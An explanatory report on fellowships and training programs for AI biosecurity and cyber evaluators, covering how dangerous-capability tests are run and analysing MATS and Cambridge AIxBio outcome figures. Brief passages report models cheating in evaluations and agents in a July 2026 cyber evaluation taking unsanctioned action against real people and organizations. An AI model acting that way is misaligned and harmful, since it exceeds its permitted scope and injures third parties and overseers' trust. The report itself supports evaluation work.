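# Fellowships and training programs for AI biosecurity and AI cyber evaluation

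## What AI biosecurity and cyber evaluators do, and how training programs are counted

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. In biosecurity, the main worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, it is that a model could break into computer systems on its own or make a human attacker faster. AI developers run these tests before they release a model. The UK government also runs them through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US government through a Commerce Department center that was called CAISI until September 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Outside groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, build tests for both developers and governments.

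AI biosecurity and cyber evaluators need working knowledge of their security field and the skill to build and run model evaluations. People who have both are hard to find. When CAISI advertised for someone to evaluate biological AI models, it used a hiring authority for occupations in which its parent agency has "a severe shortage of candidates." Fellowships, mentorship programs, scholarships and government appointments are meant to help fill the gap. Whether they do depends on what an evaluator's job involves and whom the organizers count as a success.

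### A biological evaluation

An evaluator begins by stating the threat. Misusing biology would take a series of steps, and a test is most informative when each of its tasks matches one of those steps. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, built on this principle. The mildest of the benchmark's three tasks is ordinary laboratory work: writing a program that makes a pipetting robot join pieces of DNA by Gibson Assembly, a standard cloning method.

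Writing that task takes a molecular biologist who knows which volumes, reagents and incubation steps determine whether the DNA joins. It also takes an engineer, because the model works as an agent with a command line, Python, web search and a simulator of the robot, and continues on its own until it submits an answer. Liu and colleagues ran the agents in Inspect, UK AISI's software framework for evaluations. A grading program then checked whether the code ran and whether each laboratory step was right, and gave partial credit. Each model attempted the task ten times. The team also had to decide how to handle refusals, and left them out of the averages.

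For the human comparison, SecureBio recruited PhD-level biologists with at least a year of molecular biology or cloning experience and two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI, which the team checked through screenshots. The experts worked a total of 175 hours across all three tasks. On the robot task, nine of them averaged 0.20 out of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.00 on every run. The researchers then tried the task on a real robot with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A person passed error messages back to the model until its script compiled, and the DNA was assembled correctly in all three attempts.

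The laboratory result is good evidence that the skill is real, but the gap between models and experts is harder to interpret. Some of the biologists made programming mistakes despite their two years of Python, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the coding format hurt their performance. They also point out that there is no agreed definition of an expert. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods, has a different problem. A score of 31% beats the median expert, but the model and the experts were scored on different sets of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model's results, explains that the experts answered only questions chosen to suit their specialties.

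Someone then has to judge what the score means for risk. ABC-Bench covers only part of the chain of steps, mostly the part that a good programmer can do at a desk. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio and its AI team, wrote that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question." Uplift studies can help answer this by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help. This work is more like running a trial than writing software. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written tasks, and a separate group of 47 people with science backgrounds and some knowledge of Python for the tasks that needed code.

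### A cyber evaluation

In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated network that security experts build for attackers to practice on. This one simulates an attack by an intruder who already has a foothold in a company's network and wants to copy data out of a protected database. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, with weaknesses placed so that 32 steps lead from the foothold to the data. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them.

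*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent setup used for earlier runs on the same range. The model alternates between reasoning and issuing commands in Kali Linux, an operating system stocked with security tools, and software condenses the record of its earlier work so that long attempts can continue. Scoring is simpler than in biology because a model either reached a step or did not. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

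Those figures depend on choices the testers made. They switched off the safeguards on the US models, so 28.5 reflects what the models can do at their most capable and is a poor guide to the versions the public gets. They also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a far lower cap, 2.5 million tokens, on a separate suite of shorter tasks. The low cap keeps models comparable over time but understates what they can do. The human completion times for those shorter tasks are also uncertain, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

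UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to and given initial access. They did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks. The test range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders deliberately included a route to the data. An evaluator needs to have attacked or defended real networks to judge how much each of these differences matters.

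Evaluators also check odd model behavior and keep the agents they test contained. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for its cyber team lists models that cheat in evaluations among the things staff look into. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

### Which skills each step needs

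Job descriptions show that employers divide this work, with some posts meant for specialists in the security field. Applicants for UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* post need a PhD in virology or a related subject, or equivalent experience, and must be able to tell scientifically meaningful model outputs from those that only sound plausible. They need to be fluent in AI but do not have to be machine-learning researchers. For its cyber team, CAISI wanted people who had found or exploited software vulnerabilities and could explain to senior officials why a given capability matters. It did not list machine-learning experience.

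Other posts are for engineers. UK AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* writes production Python and runs cloud systems and agent tooling for a team of scientists. Computational biology experience is a bonus, not a requirement. Posts that require both biology and machine learning are narrower. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post requires hands-on experience with biological AI models, practical machine-learning skill and enough biology to judge whether a result is valid.

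In cybersecurity, security expertise and programming skill overlap more, because most people who break into systems for a living already program. UK AISI's *Cybersecurity Engineer* spends 60% of the time designing evaluations, 30% on infrastructure and 10% on research and communication. The post requires strong Python, an interest in AI safety and proven experience in one kind of attack work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). The institute considers a year as a penetration tester a suitable background. A virologist who wants to build agent evaluations has much more to learn, as does a software engineer who wants to judge virology.

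Put next to the two evaluations above, the posts suggest roughly this division:

| Step | Security-field knowledge | Machine-learning engineering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the threat | Essential | Useful, for knowing what agents can attempt |
| Write or commission tasks | Essential | Needed when an agent will do the task |
| Build the agent setup | Some in biology, a lot in cyber | Essential |
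| Score the results | Essential for setting the criteria | Essential for automatic grading |
| Compare with human experts | Essential for choosing the experts | Minor; statistics matter more |
| Judge what the score means for risk | Essential | Needed to see whether the setup understated the model |

Evaluation work also involves statistics. In a December 2025 call for experts, CAISI listed measurement researchers separately from engineers and domain experts.

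No one person has to cover everything in the table. MATS's *SecureBio AI* listing, which advertises for trainees to work under SecureBio's staff, names mentors including a virologist, a research engineer with a background in genetics and computer science, and a bioinformatician who came from deep learning. For threat modeling, the mentors want trainees with a skeptical mindset and transparent reasoning; for evaluation work, they want both biosecurity knowledge and engineering skill with language models. A training program can therefore be useful without producing evaluators who can do everything. It might teach a biologist enough engineering to write good tasks while someone else handles the infrastructure.

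Lack of experience can be a bigger barrier than lack of knowledge. CAISI required applicants for its *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* position to have a year of experience designing, running and interpreting such evaluations. Unpaid work counted, so a supervised project could contribute, but a fellowship of a few months would cover only part of the year.

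### Kinds of program

A research mentorship gives a participant a project and a working researcher to supervise it. MATS, for example, organizes its projects into streams, each run by one mentor or team, and SecureBio's mentors there offer one to two hours of individual meetings a week. Short biosecurity fellowships also count as research mentorships when they center on a supervised project. A policy placement puts someone with technical training into a legislature, an agency or a think tank, where the work is more likely to involve reading evaluations than building them. In a company fellowship, an AI developer pays a visiting researcher to work on its problems, sometimes with the possibility of a job afterward.

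A government appointment is employment from the first day, usually for a fixed term. It can also be a secondment, which is a fixed-term loan from another employer. UK AISI's *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* post, for example, was open to civil servants on loan and to staff of some other public bodies on secondment. Degrees and courses teach a subject to many people at once, and students look for jobs themselves.

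These differences affect how placements should be counted. Anyone appointed to UK AISI's cyber team is in an evaluation role by definition, so a 100% placement rate there would be uninformative, and the useful measure is how long people stay. A policy fellow's placement is part of the program and may not involve evaluation. Graduates of a degree program go into many different jobs, and the university may never learn which of them test AI models.

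### From applicant to evaluator

The same sequence applies to every program. Applicants ask to join, the admitted receive a place, and graduates complete the program. A placement is a graduate's first job or posting after the program, or as part of it. It counts as a placement in an evaluation role only if the main task is designing, running or interpreting tests of AI models. Retention is the share of graduates entering evaluation roles who still hold such a role after a stated time. A person who leaves UK AISI to run evaluations at an AI company still counts as retained.

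These numbers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fellowship gets 600 applications, admits 60 people and graduates 50. A year later the organizers survey the graduates. Forty reply, and 32 of those say they work in AI safety or biosecurity. The organizers can truthfully report that 80% of respondents work in the field. But 12 of the 32 do other kinds of AI safety research, nine work in policy and seven have biosecurity jobs that don't involve AI. The other four run evaluations. They are 8% of the graduates, though the share would be somewhat higher if any of the ten who did not reply became evaluators. A retention rate of 75% two years later would mean that three of these four were still evaluators.

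### Selection and training

The fellowship may have made little difference even to those four. It accepted one applicant in ten, and people who get into such a selective program tend to have strong records and other offers. An impressive list of alumni can come from selection, meaning that the organizers picked people who would have done well anyway, or from training, meaning that the program made them more capable. A funder wants to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what participants went on to do and what they would have done without the program. Training contributes to it, but so can a stipend, an introduction to an employer, or a finished project that satisfies a job requirement.

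Researchers can separate a treatment's effect from the participants' talent and motivation by assigning the treatment at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is a good model, although it tested AI help rather than fellowships. All 153 participants went through the same safety and AI training before the researchers randomly assigned them to eight weeks of laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Talented and motivated people should have ended up in both groups, so a large difference in results would point to the AI.

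A fellowship could do the same by drawing lots among applicants near the cut-off and tracking both groups. A cheaper but weaker method is to compare the people who just got in with those who just missed. If the invented fellowship tracked the 60 best applicants it turned away, and three of them became evaluators anyway, the estimated effect would be about one extra evaluator instead of four, and a difference of one person could easily be luck. Rejected applicants may also have gone to a rival fellowship, which would make this one look less useful than it was. If an employer had only one vacancy, a graduate who filled it may have displaced another able candidate.

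## MATS: a research mentorship program with biosecurity and security tracks

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a nonprofit that pays people to spend ten to twelve weeks on an AI safety research project under an experienced researcher. It ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22 and works mainly from Berkeley, California, and London. By late summer 2026, it had 631 alumni. Biological and cyber evaluation is a small part of the program, and many alumni studied other parts of AI safety, such as interpreting models' internal workings. But MATS opened a Biosecurity track in autumn 2026, and some of its mentors build dangerous-capability evaluations for a living.

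### Getting in

Applicants choose one or more of seven broad research tracks and later pick streams within them. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS asked all applicants to provide written answers and two references and to take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the Empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, then took one or two tests of research judgment and technical skill. The coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants to Biosecurity and Systems Security went straight to choosing streams. Mentors read the applications to their streams, often interviewed or tested candidates, and ranked the ones they wanted. MATS combined those rankings with applicants' preferences to decide the offers.

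For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7%. The biggest cut came before mentor review, when a language model graded the applications and 1,187 of the 1,991 people who had passed the first screen went no further. Mentors then ranked 189 of the remaining 804. Of those 189, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives a cohort of 120 fellows with 100 mentors, the largest up to that point.

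MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the grading formula for the Empirical track. Research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical score. Applicants lost up to 40% of their research score if their experience was far from the streams they wanted. A virologist or penetration tester with little machine-learning experience would have started at a disadvantage, at least in that track.

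### Research, pay and the extension

Fellows normally work 40 hours a week. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, they can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager who helps them plan and deal with obstacles. They usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a symposium. MATS also runs workshops and seminars, but fellows spend most of their time on their research project, so they learn to build evaluations mainly if the project involves building one.

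MATS offered summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus $12,000 for computing. It offered autumn fellows $5,000 a month over ten weeks, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Winter 2027 fellows will get $6,400 a month, and those in technical streams can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. The computing money is especially useful for evaluation work because long attempts at a cyber range use many tokens.

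MATS held its first autumn cohort in 2026, beginning its move to three cohorts a year. It has not published the size of that cohort.

After the main program, fellows can apply for a six- to twelve-month extension, which will pay winter 2027 fellows $7,680 a month. MATS accepts roughly 80% of extension applicants. After one 2025 program, MATS reported at the time, 75 of all 98 fellows continued into the extension.

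The extension could matter more than the main program to someone who wants an evaluation job. Twelve weeks of evaluation work and a nine-month extension would total about a year, the amount of experience CAISI wanted from its lead biologist. Fellows also tend to finish their work during the extension. Many participants in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that it was often the only place where they produced work that outsiders could assess. MATS is now adding a Residency that will support researchers for 6 to 24 months, and it lists building evaluations as one of the problems they could work on.

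### What Biosecurity fellows work on

When it launched the track, MATS set out six research areas:

- finding pandemic pathogens in genetic sequence data
- discovering antiviral drugs with AI
- screening orders for synthetic DNA
- building protective equipment and other emergency defenses
- policy and forecasting
- testing biological AI models for dangerous capabilities and building safeguards for them

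Only the last of these is mainly about evaluating models. The streams changed between the first and second cohorts, and evaluation now makes up a larger share of them. The table lists the main streams.

| Stream | What fellows work on | Evaluation of AI models? | Cohort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous scientific capabilities | Evaluations and safeguards for models that work with laboratories or attempt new science | Yes, alongside safeguards | Autumn 2026, winter 2027 |
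| Lila Sciences | Dangerous-capability tests in biology, chemistry and materials science; monitoring of models in automated laboratories | Yes | Winter 2027 |
| Active Site | Measuring how AI changes what people can do in biology | Yes | Winter 2027 |
| SecureBio AI | Threat models and benchmarks for biological misuse | Yes, or threat modeling | Winter 2027 |
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | DNA order screening; some tests of biological AI models | In some projects | Autumn 2026, winter 2027 |
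| Pathogen detection | Tools that find dangerous pathogens in genetic data | No | Autumn 2026, winter 2027 |
| Physical defenses | Protective equipment and shelters | No | Autumn 2026, winter 2027 |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | Priority countermeasures against biological threats | No | Autumn 2026 |

The Lila Sciences stream resembles an apprenticeship in evaluation. Its mentor, David Peinador Veiga, leads the design of dangerous-capability tests at the company. According to MATS, he also developed biosafety tests that appear in the system cards (safety reports published with a model) for Meta's Muse Spark and several Claude models.

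The Active Site mentor offers data from a new uplift study. According to the MATS listing for winter 2027, the data include chat logs, laboratory notebook entries, surveys and measurements for each task, and the mentor expects to have them ready when the fellow arrives. This makes the project feasible, since a fellow could hardly recruit participants, run a similar trial and analyze it in twelve weeks. The laboratory phase alone of the 153-person trial described earlier lasted eight weeks.

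MATS's suggested projects for a SecureBio stream led by Seth Donoughe include judging whether a model's scientific hypotheses are new and plausible, and comparing how much different companies' misuse filters reduce risk.

Fellows in the physical defenses stream help decide which protective equipment to stockpile and how to improvise more of it, which they can do without testing AI models. Pathogen detection is closer to AI evaluation. In autumn 2026, SecureBio's detection team wanted a fellow to find out whether language models trained on genomes could flag surprising sequences. That project would measure a model's performance, but to learn whether it helps defenders rather than whether it is dangerous.

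Even in its evaluation streams, MATS is not set up to teach a biologist software engineering from scratch. Fourth Eon's autumn listing required proficiency in Python and a good understanding of how biological molecules work. Another autumn mentor, whose topics included AI-enabled bioweapons uplift, offered two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and warned applicants, "I will not debug code." Someone who already has some skill in both programming and biology can get valuable practice, but someone with only one would rely heavily on other fellows and self-study.

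MATS expects all Biosecurity fellows to take seriously information hazards, which are knowledge that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Mentors and fellows agree on publication and disclosure rules early in the program. Fourth Eon also requires its fellows to sign an agreement covering confidentiality and a pre-publication review of dual-use risks. These restrictions are reasonable, but they may leave fellows with less work to show employers, and they make published papers a poor measure of what the track produces.

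### What Systems Security fellows work on

According to MATS's *Systems Security* listing, fellows in this track protect the systems that AI runs on, such as data centers, chips and the files that hold a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The track is not a cyber counterpart to the Biosecurity track, and MATS also separates it from work on jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

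Fellows in one stream look for unexpected ways that information can leak through data-center hardware, including power supplies and cooling equipment. Another stream is mentored by the SL5 Task Force, which is building a prototype data center meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Other fellows study how governments could verify that computing power is being used as agreed. One mentor has fellows hack real AI products to show that the products are insecure. This work comes closest to cyber evaluation because fellows practice attacking live systems, but it teaches them how secure a product is rather than how well a model can attack.

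The security track recruits vulnerability researchers, government security staff and people who compete in hacking contests. Machine-learning expertise is preferred but not required. CAISI sought much the same background for its cyber evaluation team, so the track may compete with evaluation teams for recruits as well as train people for them.

In 2026, MATS offered a separate stream on realistic benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity in both its summer and autumn cohorts. It was a better option for anyone who wanted to build cyber evaluations. Defensive benchmarks measure how well a model protects systems, but building them takes many of the same skills as building tests of a model's ability to attack.

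### How many fellows the tracks have

MATS has not published the number of fellows in either track. The closest figures for Systems Security come from Compute Infrastructure, a summer 2026 track that seems to be its predecessor. That track had 277 applicants, of whom 14 made a mentor's ranked list and six got offers. The number of offers for the track itself may be lower than six, because MATS counted each applicant under every track they selected.

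There is no comparable figure for Biosecurity. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* page lists nine Biosecurity streams for winter 2027. Recent cohorts have had one to two fellows per mentor, with 120 fellows for 100 mentors in summer 2026 and about 80 for 40 in winter 2025. If each stream took one or two fellows, the track would have 9 to 18, including four to eight in the four evaluation-focused streams. This is a rough guess, since some streams have several mentors and others may take nobody.

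Even a published total for the Biosecurity track would be ambiguous, because seven of its nine streams, including all the evaluation streams, also belong to the Empirical track. MATS could count the same fellow under either track.

The first Biosecurity cohort finished on December 4, 2026, so there is no record yet of the jobs its fellows took afterward. All of MATS's published outcomes come from earlier cohorts, which had no biosecurity track.

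### The 2024 alumni survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed participants from its first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023. Seventy-two (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said they were working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. This group was made up of the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control and the 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

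More than half of the alumni did not reply, and those who had left the field had less reason to. The 72 respondents were 46% of the total, so MATS had about 157 alumni from those programs, of whom about 85 did not answer. The 78% of respondents who worked in the field amounts to 56 people. The true share was therefore between about 36% (56 of 157), if none of the nonrespondents worked in the field, and about 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did.

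Neither extreme is likely. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, the share would be about 57%, which is well below 78% but would still be a good result for a short research program.

The range is lower for people with jobs or internships, from 22% to 76% of all alumni, because only 35 respondents were in that group. Independent research can be valuable, but it may depend on a short grant, and people can do it without being hired.

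MATS's follow-up of its spring 2024 extension shows that people could be "working on AI safety" without an employer in the field. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 participants answered questions about their careers. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety. MATS's summary lists only one person (6%) at a technical safety organization, but a later passage in the same review gives the share who had found work at established organizations as about 17%, which would be three people. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no work. With so few respondents, one person changes a percentage by almost six points.

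### The 80% headline

MATS has used higher and more recent figures in its recruitment announcements. In autumn 2025, it wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, it gave the figure as about 80% of alumni and omitted the cut-off date. By late summer 2026, the figure was 75% of alumni who had graduated before 2026.

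MATS did not explain in any of these announcements how it reached the 80% figure, and it gave no response rate or definition of safety or security work. The figure cannot come from the 2024 survey alone, because that survey covered programs only through summer 2023. MATS could have used a newer survey, online profiles or its staff's knowledge, each of which would have different errors.

Dropping the cut-off date also changed who was counted. In autumn 2025, 75 of the 98 fellows from the latest program were continuing in MATS's own extension. If MATS counted them as working in AI safety, its figure included people it was still training. The fall from 80% to 75% could mean that newer graduates are struggling to find work, or just that they have had less time to look.

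### The late-2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The published analysis covers 106 of them, sorted by the latest cohort each person had joined, and gives no response rate. In the table below, a cohort number ending in .1 marks an extension, so 5.1 is the spring 2024 extension. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models.

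| Latest cohort | Respondents | AI safety organization | Frontier lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

These numbers don't match the written conclusions. The lowest share working at AI safety organizations in the table is 83%, but the range in one takeaway is "50–80%+" across cohorts. Increased research or technical skill was the most common answer among alumni, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger résumé and 24 for professional connections. Yet according to another takeaway, alumni credited connections and a stronger résumé more often than new skills.

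Across all cohorts, the table lists about 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people must be in both columns. That is possible if a safety team at a frontier lab counts as a safety organization, but then the columns do not describe two kinds of employer. The frontier-lab figures also look too high. They include all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension, whereas MATS's follow-up of 18 people from the same extension found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and succeeded. The four may have moved since then, but a coding error seems at least as likely.

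This analysis has no named author. It is on a website that also holds the summer 2026 admission figures, and the home page, MATS (2026), has a creation date of May 10, 2026 but no author. Whoever wrote the analysis almost certainly worked at or for MATS, since they had its application records and its mentors' ratings of fellows, and made recommendations for the next selection round.

An AI coding assistant probably did much of the work. One note about a faulty application form ends with "Saved to project memory," a phrase such tools use when they store information for later. The text, written weeks before the summer 2026 cohort began, also describes that cohort as having already run. The admissions page has the same kind of mistake as the survey page. Its text gives Compute Infrastructure higher pass rates than the Empirical track at most stages, but the table shows lower rates at every stage.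 Simple counts, such as the number of applications and offers, are probably reliable. The conclusions need checking against the tables, and the employer categories against the original survey answers.

### What the surveys leave out about evaluators

These figures don't show how many MATS alumni test AI models for a living. The 2024 survey grouped alumni by whether they worked on alignment, and the recruitment announcements use the term "AI safety/security." The 2025 analysis grouped alumni by type of employer, so evaluators at UK AISI, Anthropic and SecureBio would be counted under government, frontier labs and safety organizations respectively, along with colleagues who do different work.

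MATS shifted its winter 2025 cohort away from interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, and toward evaluations and oversight, so more of its recent graduates have probably practiced evaluation. But evaluations include tests of whether a model deceives its users, which require no knowledge of biology or hacking. MATS has interviewed hiring managers about the people they need, but it has not published its graduates' placements by type of work.

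### Fellows and rejected applicants

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison between participants and rejected applicants. MATS was among the most open of the 17, but it too relied on alumni to judge its effect. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining the two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, because "possibly" is a weak claim.

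Thomas-Walters noted that 30 percent of alumni in the same survey said they would have taken part without any stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS would be getting credit for its choice of fellows. But Ryan Kidd, MATS's chief executive, has written that many rejected applicants are "very proficient" researchers or engineers who cannot find better options. He thinks the realistic alternative to MATS is to move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answers an email. If he is right, the program could have a large effect even on people who were already committed.

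That is a reason to compare the two groups, which Kidd discussed in a reply to Thomas-Walters. He said that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, not to recruit people who would never have entered the field. He opposed selecting applicants at random because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose who they work with. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long wait given how fast AI is advancing. He also said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, had studied MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results, and that MATS was preparing an updated analysis of its own.

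Kidd's objections to a lottery have much less force against Thomas-Walters's actual proposal, which is to look up what past applicants on either side of the cut-off are doing now. Mentors would not have to accept anyone they had not chosen. The comparison could also test Kidd's claim about speed by measuring how long each group took to find a first job in the field. MATS already tracks its alumni's publications, as its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows, and could run the same search for applicants it rejected.

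The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would be a natural comparison group, since at least one mentor had ranked each of them. They may not have been much weaker than the people who got offers. In three earlier cohorts, application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but not who did well. These predictions were weak partly because mentors rate only the people they accept, who are more alike than the whole pool. Even so, small differences between applicants near the cut-off probably do little to predict how well they would perform.

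Some rejected applicants would get in later, which would complicate the comparison. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 567 people in the summer 2026 pool who had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Researchers would need to record which rejected applicants later got into MATS or a rival program such as Anthropic's fellowship.

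One cohort might be enough to detect a large effect on careers in general. If 75% of the 126 people with offers were working in AI safety a year later, against 60% of the 63 on the waiting list, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Evaluation roles are too rare for one cohort to show an effect. If eight people with offers and two on the waiting list became evaluators, the gap would be three points with a margin of about six, and MATS would have to combine several cohorts to learn whether it had made any difference.

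## The Cambridge AIxBio fellowship and other short biosecurity fellowships

MATS mentors pick fellows who can already contribute to their projects, which leaves little room for people who are still deciding whether to work in biosecurity. Grace Braithwaite, a former doctor who cofounded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in 2023, kept noticing a lack of fellowships for such people, some of whom wanted to build their skills and others to try out the field. The hub began in Cambridge, England, as a reading group and speaker series. Braithwaite became its first full-time employee in November 2025, with backing from Coefficient Giving. By then, people were already applying to a fellowship that the hub had set up with ERA.

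ERA, which some listings call the Existential Risk Alliance, had run full-time AI research fellowships in Cambridge for about five years. It had an office, research managers and an admissions process, and the hub knew people in biosecurity. They called the new program the AIxBiosecurity fellowship, or AIxBio for short. "AIxBio" is the field's label for work on how AI changes biological risks and defenses.

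### Two cohorts in 2026

ERA scheduled the first cohort for January 26 to March 20, 2026. Fellows worked full time for eight weeks, alone or in groups, with an expert mentor and support from a research manager. They received £5,250, free accommodation, travel expenses and meals during working hours. The second cohort started on July 6 and lasted ten weeks. EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub* (2026), a notice on the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's website, lists the pay as a pro rata annual salary of £34,125. That is about £6,560 for ten weeks, the same weekly rate as for the first cohort. ERA also offered help with visas and, for a few fellows, funding while they moved into a new job.

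Anyone aged 18 or over could apply. ERA suggested backgrounds in policy, life sciences, public health or machine learning, and thought the program would especially suit PhD students, early-career researchers and professionals moving from related fields. Applicants to the first cohort submitted a written application by November 5 and had interviews the following week. ERA sent final offers in the last week of November.

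ERA admits people to its AI fellowships first and then finds each a mentor, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also matched AIxBio mentors to fellows' projects. MATS admits only applicants a mentor wants. ERA's method is easier for career changers, since a biologist doesn't have to convince a working evaluator that they can already program. But it means that no evaluator has checked whether a new fellow is ready for an evaluation project.

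ERA suggested four directions for research:

- designing evaluation frameworks for AI models that raise biosecurity concerns
- governing biological AI that has both helpful and harmful uses
- mapping the threats that AI-enabled research tools create
- designing defenses, such as early warning systems and contact tracing

Only the first of the four is about evaluating models, and a fellow could work on it by writing a paper on how to test models without testing any. Neither ERA's announcement nor Braithwaite's account gives the number of fellows or the topics they worked on. In their final week, the fellows presented posters at a symposium that the hub held for more than 90 people at the Cambridge Union. A list of the poster titles would largely settle how many of the projects were evaluations.

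### Half of the first cohort in biosecurity jobs

Braithwaite wrote that around half of the first cohort were "now in biosecurity jobs." The post reminded readers of a May 11 funding deadline, so it appeared no more than about seven weeks after the fellows finished.

Hiring often takes longer than that. Some of the fellows who had jobs by early May probably applied for them during or before the fellowship, and a few may have had the same job all along. ERA had invited applications from people who wanted to deepen their expertise in biosecurity research, and it lets employed professionals take leave to join its AI fellowships. Braithwaite didn't say how many fellows worked in biosecurity before January. If two members of a ten-person cohort were on leave from biosecurity jobs and three found new ones, "around half" would be accurate, but only three people would have moved into the field.

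The early date could also make the program look worse than it was. PhD students were one of the groups ERA most wanted, and a student who went back to finish a thesis would count as not having a job. Other fellows may have found work over the summer. A second count a year after the program would be more useful, particularly if it separated new jobs from old ones and left out people still studying.

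The numbers are almost certainly small. ERA's AI fellowships typically have 8 to 12 fellows per stream. If the AIxBio cohort was roughly that size, half of it would be four to six people, and one person more or less would change the result by about ten percentage points.

Few biosecurity jobs are evaluation roles, either. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity organizations share their news, advertised 15 kinds of post in July, including a chief operating officer, an executive assistant, a specialist in protective masks and a researcher on clinical trial policy. The closest to an evaluation role was leading threat modeling for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at Google DeepMind. A post for an AI safety scientist at Biohub, which maintains AI models of proteins, might also involve testing. The list probably understates the demand for evaluators,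 because SecureBio and Active Site had given their updates in the June issue. Still, if the first AIxBio fellows took jobs in roughly these proportions, the expected number of evaluators among them would be less than one. They may have been more interested in testing models than the average biosecurity applicant, since they had chosen an AI program, so anywhere from zero to two evaluators would be unsurprising.

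ERA's *Alumni outcomes* provides little evidence about where AIxBio fellows go next. It names 27 of the more than 200 people ERA has supported, selected as success stories, and the accompanying testimonials are from people who attended between 2022 and 2025, before the AIxBio fellowship existed. Three of the 27 are at UK AISI and one is listed at the US AI Safety Institute, an earlier name for CAISI, so some of ERA's AI fellows have gone on to the government bodies that test models. None is listed at a specialist biosecurity organization.

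One of those testimonials does concern biosecurity. A 2025 fellow credited ERA with "a big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether removing hazardous biology from a model's training data makes the model safer. The fellow mostly described help getting the work in front of AI companies. For someone who already had the technical skills, that help may have been more useful than any training.

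### Whether the fellowship continues into 2027

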